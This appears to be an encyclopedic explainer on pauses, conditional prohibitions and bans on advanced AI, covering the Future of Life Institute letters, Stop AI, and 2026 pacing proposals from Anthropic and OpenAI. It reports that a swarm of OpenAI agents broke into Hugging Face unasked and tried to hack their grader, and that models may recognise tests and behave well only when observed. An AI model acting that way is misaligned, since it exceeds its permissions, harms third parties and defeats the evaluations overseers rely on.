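# Attitudes of AI developers and researchers to permanent bans and temporary pauses on advanced AI

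## What is the difference between a pause, a conditional prohibition and a permanent ban?

Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians, and some heads of AI companies, have asked for a halt to the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. Most of them fear that humans could lose control of a system more capable than its makers, and many think this could lead to human extinction. Some want a break of a few months, others want the work to stop until researchers can show that it is safe, and a few want governments to outlaw the most capable systems permanently. The words "pause", "moratorium", "freeze" and "ban" do not correspond exactly to these positions, and journalists and researchers have applied several of them to the same petition.

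### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, along with those being trained to surpass them. Because the most capable systems keep changing, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold of computing power, and includes the agents and robots that companies build on the underlying models. A legal stop needs a threshold that inspectors can measure, so many proposals base this threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model.

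Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a ban using its definition would apply much earlier.

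Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Some writers ask for more. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wanted machine objectives to match human values. An obedient system with a malicious user would fail that test.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. The plaintiffs in a November 2026 lawsuit against five AI companies fear that developers will hand over the design of each new generation to AI with little human oversight, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic among five firms sued over AI control claims*. Recursive self-improvement could also make a halt to AI development harder to maintain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that AI able to automate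 its own development could find more efficient algorithms that cancel out a limit on hardware.

### Four features of any stop

Proposals to halt advanced AI differ in what they cover, how long they last, what would lift them, and whether they apply to the whole world or to one country or company. A temporary pause ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A conditional prohibition has no end date and lifts only if the technology passes a stated test, such as proof of safety or public consent. A permanent ban stays in force unless it is repealed. The first two categories overlap, since a pause that depends on a condition can last as long as a conditional prohibition. Often the difference is whether the proposers expect the halt to end soon.

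Pauses and bans differ in whom they cover as much as in how long they last. The lawsuit of November 2026 would bind only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. The head of one of the groups behind it wants a freeze "until the technology is under control" and Americans have a say in its future, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for global enforcement, because anyone building superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. It also argues for a long halt, because five years might cut the risk substantially and still not be enough.

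The conditions for lifting restrictions have received the least attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. His example is a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. The cap rises each time a relaxation condition is met, and raising it far enough amounts to ending the agreement.

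The options Finke considers for a ban's exit clause include a fixed date followed by a vote on extension, the approval of a council of experts, and no exit condition at all. A date is easy to verify but may have nothing to do with whether the danger has passed. A council could follow the danger more closely, though governments might weigh the risks differently from their experts and resent the loss of control. Finke found no criteria for voiding the whole treaty in the earlier treaties he examined on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment. He also notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end any treaty if they all consent, so they could end even a ban with no exit clause.

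### Three texts on the grid

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model, released that month. The institute wanted a public and verifiable pause that would "include all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. According to The Decoder, early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers at Google's AI company DeepMind. The letter later passed 31,000 signatures.

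The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a pause of at least six months, but sets no maximum length and no clear condition for lifting it. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that their effects will be good and their risks manageable, but it did not make either of these a condition for ending the pause. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also denied wanting a pause or ban on all AI research, or on products already on the market. Even so, the web address of Fortune's report included the words "6 month ban". According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the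 letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

The Future of Life Institute's second appeal, in October 2025, was much shorter. It asked for superintelligence to be prohibited until two conditions were met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". A system that every scientist thought safe would therefore stay prohibited if the public refused it. The text has no end date and doesn't name a country, an enforcer or a measurable threshold. The prohibition would not cover AI short of superintelligence, including models far more capable than GPT-4.

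The signatories were unusually varied. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed alongside five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, also signed. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures.

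Stop AI is a civil-disobedience group based in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In its written proposal, the group calls on governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI", because it believes no experiment could ever show that such a system will stay safe. The ban would also cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, and existing ones would be destroyed. The group would first cap training at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly what GPT-4 took. It would then lower the cap for neural networks to 10¹², ten trillion times lower, to guard against more efficient training methods. It accepts that some infrastructure would collapse as a result.

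Stop AI's proposed ban has no condition for lifting it. To keep one from being added, the group would require members of its proposed federal agency to believe that controlling the AI it wants banned is impossible. The group is less consistent about what the ban would cover. Stop AI (2026) calls for a "permanent global ban" on superintelligence alone, while *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes the group's goal as a binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence.

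| Feature | Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter | Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement | Stop AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | General-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above, existing ones included |
| Duration | At least six months | No end date | Permanent |
| Lifting condition | None stated | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | None |
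| Reach | All AI labs, with governments as a fallback | Not stated | Worldwide, beginning with the United States |
| Type | Temporary pause | Conditional prohibition | Permanent ban |

### Is the 2025 Statement a ban?

Most journalists described the superintelligence petition as a call for a ban, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper, uses the term "moratorium" instead.

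The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes opposing statements on whether the proposal is a ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that "experts want to ban it", while Stuart Russell says, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Russell describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction.

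Tegmark's word fits the immediate effect, since a company that started building superintelligence tomorrow would break the law. Russell's description fits the structure, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Medicines regulators do the same to drug makers when they keep every untested drug off the market, and hardly anyone calls that a ban on drugs. Which description seems natural probably depends on whether one expects developers to be able to pass the test.

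The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, denies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it is a call to pause at present. Its loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within a few years, and if they are right, he argues, any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime. One of those critics, the policy writer Dean Ball, wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Ball seems to have taken "never" as a statement of principle and "until" as a policy that some authority would have to run. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed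 that the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball.

Ball's paraphrase is also stricter than the text, which requires scientific consensus and does not mention proof. thezvi doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. If the test does require proof, and proof is unattainable, the conditional prohibition works as a permanent ban, whatever its drafters intended.

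The same blurring affects the opinion poll that the institute released with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans think superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. According to Transformer, that figure combines two groups: 34% who would allow superhuman AI once its safety is confirmed, and 30% who think it should never be developed. Nearly half of the people counted as supporting a conditional prohibition had therefore chosen a permanent ban.

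### Kinds of pause

People use "pause" to mean different things. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the effective altruism movement's forum. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was. Scott Alexander sorted their opinions into five groups in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.

In a Simple Pause, which the 2023 letter requested, companies stop developing advanced AI for six months or some longer fixed time. The organisers could find nobody to defend it, although several participants had signed the letter. Companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and steady progress would turn into a sudden jump. Alexander calls this a compute overhang.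 If only careful companies obeyed the pause, they would also lose their lead. The argument in favour is that a pause would allow more time for alignment research.

A Surgical Pause is meant to make better use of that time. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models, so the pause should start just before dangerous AI arrives. It should last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. Alexander writes that if the West were two years ahead of China, the right length would be 1.9999 years. In theory the leading lab could do this alone, but it might not know how close the danger was or how large its lead was.

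Under a Regulatory Pause, work on frontier models stops until governments have built an agency to examine them, as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Work on small models and minor new uses of existing models can continue. The Total Stop appeals to people who expect a deceptive AI to fool any regulator, or a powerful AI to be dangerous even inside a test lab. The last group wanted No Pause. Nora Belrose, who argued for this position, expected a pause to drive the work into illegal labs and countries that care less about safety.

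Most participants agreed that any pause would be temporary because it would become hard to enforce, regardless of any conditions for lifting it. Training methods and chips keep improving, and once a laptop is enough to train a dangerous model, there is no easy way to enforce a stop. Alexander could imagine even a Total Stop, which is meant to be permanent, delaying AI by only a few decades.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, told Astral Codex Ten that these distinctions were influenced too much by opponents. Campaigners like her mostly want a long pause in which alignment might succeed or regulation take shape, "or during which we don't die if alignment isn't going to be possible". If alignment proved impossible, her pause would have no end. *Deconfusing Pauses* also distinguishes a moratorium meant to prevent AGI for the long term from measures that only slow it down to buy time.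 The second approach, often called pacing, lets capabilities grow at a rate that safety work can match.

### "Indefinite" and "permanent"

"Indefinite" means without a set end date, but writers often use it to mean "permanent". Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses it in the first sense, for a pause with no predictable expiry date, "without necessarily lasting forever". It quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, a phrase that doesn't specify whether anything could end the moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders was more explicit when he announced a bill in September 2026 that combined a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

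The 2025 Statement and Stop AI's proposal both lack an end date, so either could be called an indefinite ban. But if the public wanted superintelligence and scientists came to agree that it could be built safely, the Statement would no longer prohibit it, while Stop AI's proposal still would.

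## What have the heads of the leading AI companies said they would accept?

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, both asked for slower progress in frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants laws to pace the work but still rejects a pause. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise those limits as safety methods improve. Each company has also published a sentence about when it would stop, or would choose never to build superintelligence. Both held back some of their work during the year.

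### Dario Amodei

In January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he said, authoritarian countries would carry on. He did not see how anyone could convince them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of a meaningful way to enforce a halt.

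Amodei thought "a slight moderation" in AI development was possible. He said democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. He also saw a decent chance that much stronger action would one day be necessary, but he wanted better evidence of an imminent, concrete danger first.

By September, two developments had persuaded Amodei that the industry had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second development was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei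 feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Pacing, as he defines it, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would check that they had. His plan has three steps:

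1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

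Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have done little with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. This resembles the case for what Scott Alexander's classification calls a Surgical Pause, in which time is most valuable once models are advanced, except that Amodei wants to gain the time by slowing development rather than stopping it.

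On 30 November Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The first reason applies only to a halt that leaves some countries out, because if China and every other country stopped too, no authoritarian state would build advanced AI first. To oppose a worldwide halt, Amodei has to rely on his argument from January that nobody could negotiate or enforce one.

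The second reason counts against any halt, but much more against a permanent one. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A two-year pause would delay such cures by up to two years, while a permanent ban would give up any that only superintelligence could find.

The other two reasons depend on the third, because if nobody can build advanced AI safely, nobody can get its benefits or gain from winning a race to build it. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments rather than being fixed, and that good choices can make it very small, though never zero.

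The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants Amodei to say, as Scott Alexander has requested, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still say no. In that case, Amodei would have to justify his position by the benefits of AI and the prospect of safety, without the argument about authoritarian states.

Part 2 also sets out five principles for US legislation, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training, internal use and release. Government bodies or licensed auditors would test the model, and evaluators would work inside the companies. After a large gain in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one,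 and a regulator could extend the wait. The authorities could also block the training or deployment of a model that had reached a given level of capability without the safety and security to match. Amodei opposes a pause, but this last power would let a regulator impose one on individual companies until they met the standard.

### Sam Altman and Greg Brockman

Altman endorsed Amodei's September essay, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). On 30 November, he and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and do not ask for a general pause.

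They propose two principles. One is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment increases and as human capabilities grow. The other is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

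Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, a developer that had solved alignment would still have to stay under the limit. Amodei's argument in Part 2 is mostly about building AI carefully enough, and he proposes no limit on how capable AI can be relative to people.

In a post on X the same day, Altman said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and admitted that it was "not a natural position" for him. He has also rejected gradually handing control to AI. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he thinks it "would be very bad" if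 the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it at the cost of human control over the future. Altman and Brockman call this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make.

Like the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, OpenAI's proposal is a conditional prohibition, because it would bar developers from crossing a limit until they pass a test. The Statement sets a single limit, at superintelligence, whereas OpenAI would allow superintelligence and set a series of limits, each of which developers could cross by showing that their safeguards were good enough.

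### How to measure the limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next:

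L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the token at position i. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the models at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

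Pachocki worries that AI might transform pretraining research as suddenly as it transformed mathematics, perhaps as early as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would advance fast enough. He suggests, as an example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning that a model writes out while it works on a problem. Brockman has said that this method may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki does not give a figure for the first limit.

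He concedes that perplexity is a flawed shared measure. Labs use different test data, and OpenAI took its figures from its internal codebase. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, because some of what people write is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller drops in perplexity will mean larger increases in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would permit larger and larger increases.

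Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed with Pachocki that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

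His main objection concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It can make a model far more capable and leave its pretraining loss unchanged. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
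|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would likewise have allowed most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

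Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss. Some would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. According to IT之家, he would combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors stationed at the companies, and a waiting period before companies use a frontier model to develop its successor.

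Many earlier proposals used computing power as the measure, but that has problems too. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer, so a legal threshold at that level would not have covered them. A METR researcher quoted by thezvi was unsure whether perplexity was the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently.

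Pachocki and Kaplan accept that developers should hold back at some point until safety work catches up. They disagree about how to tell when a company has reached that point, and neither has given a numerical threshold.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman do not say how long the halt lasted or what ended it. According to Business Today, Brockman has also said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

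Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The company will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety by January.

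Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. The company now requires its most sensitive models to be trained on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but security and safety research can go ahead. Amodei regards the wait as a first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

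These measures are small compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is only about a tenth of a year. Development has also been speeding up. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV.

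Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, which said the reason was to protect its models from theft. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

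### Other company heads, and the Security Council

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has come closer than Amodei to answering Alexander's question. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Supporting a pause on that condition may commit a company to little. In June, Tech Trenches had dismissed Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did so too, arguing that the pledge "never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse.

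In September 2026, Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, supported Amodei's call to slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI division, has said that people must never accept handing society over to AI. This objection to losing control leaves open whether he would accept any kind of halt.

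On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the United Nations Security Council. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what models can do, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Delangue argued for open-source AI. He said his company had been attacked by AI and had used AI to defend itself, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

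In press accounts of the session, none of the three asked for a pause, but the US government rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Amodei's second and third steps both need the US government's help.

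### The promises to stop

Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is a much stronger conclusion than that its next model is unsafe, so the company could delay one unsafe model after another without ever reaching it. The "we" in his sentence is Anthropic, so the company would be the judge, and he names no result or event that would settle the matter.

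OpenAI says it prefers never building superintelligence to building it in a way that surrenders human control. Its leaders don't have to make that choice as long as they believe they can build it and keep control. They also don't define a surrender of control. Altman's opposition to a gradual handover suggests that he would include a slow loss of control as well as a sudden one, but it doesn't make clear how anyone would recognise a slow loss.

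OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't name a body that would make the decision. UA.News sees this as the main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei asks Congress to give regulators the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI doesn't explain governments' role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Monitorability and perplexity might eventually provide a test for OpenAI's first threshold, but that test would be for deciding when to continue, and neither company has published one for deciding when to give up.

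It is also unclear how much Amodei's promise would achieve, since it covers only Anthropic. He said in January that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. Stopping would keep Anthropic from causing a catastrophe itself and might alarm governments into acting. If Amodei concluded that nobody could build AI safely, the obvious remedy would be a worldwide ban, but he thinks nobody could enforce one.

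### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think these calls for restraint serve the companies' commercial interests. In 2025 David Sacks, then an AI adviser at the White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. UA.News, which recounts the charge, notes that Amodei would let regulators define how close to the frontier a company must be before the rules apply. Startups and developers of open-source models therefore cannot tell whether the law he proposes would cover them. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would help the labs' finances, since each new model costs more than the last and investors would see a clearer path to profit.

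The timing adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Part 2 appeared, and rose 15.9% the day it appeared. But the rise is weak evidence. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, replying to the charge of regulatory capture, argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching the AI debate and distrusts the industry. Business loses power over an issue as it becomes more politically important.

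Amodei's proposal also fits the charge poorly. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for the opposite. However, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, and one of its main lobbyists then promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

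Companies can have commercial reasons to support or oppose a slowdown. Huang has a financial reason to oppose one, because Nvidia sells the hardware for AI data centres. Companies that favour a slowdown also have a legitimate reason to want a law, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down might be breaking antitrust rules. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

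The complaint that nobody can verify Anthropic's delay is more serious, because it would apply even if Amodei's motives were good. His answer is the embedded evaluators, who could check a company's claims from inside. thezvi calls that commitment excellent but says the labs have not given evaluators the promised full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Does Amodei assume that safety is achievable?

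Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to Part 2. He thinks Amodei asserts without argument that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of why Amodei thinks he would find out and stop if it could not. Without that belief, Mowshowitz adds, Anthropic's strategy is hard to justify, since a company that competes at the frontier to set a good example also pushes its rivals to go faster.

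In his January essay, Amodei disputes the usual argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He writes that it "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. The argument assumes that a model relentlessly pursues a single goal, but Amodei says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically more complex, with a range of humanlike motives that come from training on human writing. He thinks people who do not build these systems underestimate how often tidy theories about them turn out to be wrong.

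This is a reasonable argument that doom is not certain, but it does not show that developers can make the risk very small, which his third reason requires. Amodei accepts that misalignment has a measurable chance of occurring and is not easy to address. He also worries that training could produce dangerous traits that stay hidden in tests, because models can behave differently in different circumstances.

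It is even harder to tell whether Anthropic would notice a failure. According to IT之家, Anthropic's larger recent models score better on its automated tests for misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan warns that these results are difficult to interpret because models have become better at recognising when they are being evaluated. A model that can detect a test might behave well only during the test. Pachocki expects that as models improve, they will recognise tests more often and the main methods of checking alignment will work less well.

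Anthropic has delayed a training run without first concluding that safety is impossible, so it does act on lesser doubts. Embedded evaluators might also notice a problem that the company had missed or chosen to overlook. But they would be studying the same models, and would have the same difficulty telling whether a model behaves well only when it is being observed.

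## What do researchers and engineers inside the companies say?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about preparing to slow AI development. Nearly all work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, and they include Dario Amodei, several chief scientists, engineers and recruiters. They did not ask for a pause or a ban, and they disagree about whether either would be wise. One signatory thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while another has promised to fight to keep any pause from becoming permanent.

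### What the signatories asked for

The statement appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown across the frontier.

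They therefore ask the US government to back "an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is a few sentences long. It gives no date, capability threshold or event that would start or end a slowdown, and it would not require any company to change its pace now. It does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

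The signatories do not say what the tools would be. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies want a neutral, government-backed scheme that could verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts suggest an agreement like those on nuclear arms, in which each side accepts limits and can check on the other.

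akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of the list from the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The shares of staff below are rough. They come from Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes and who divided that day's signatures by the number of people listing each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff | Some senior signatories |
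|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | about 10% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Jack Clark and Chris Olah, co-founders |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Saachi Jain, head of safety |
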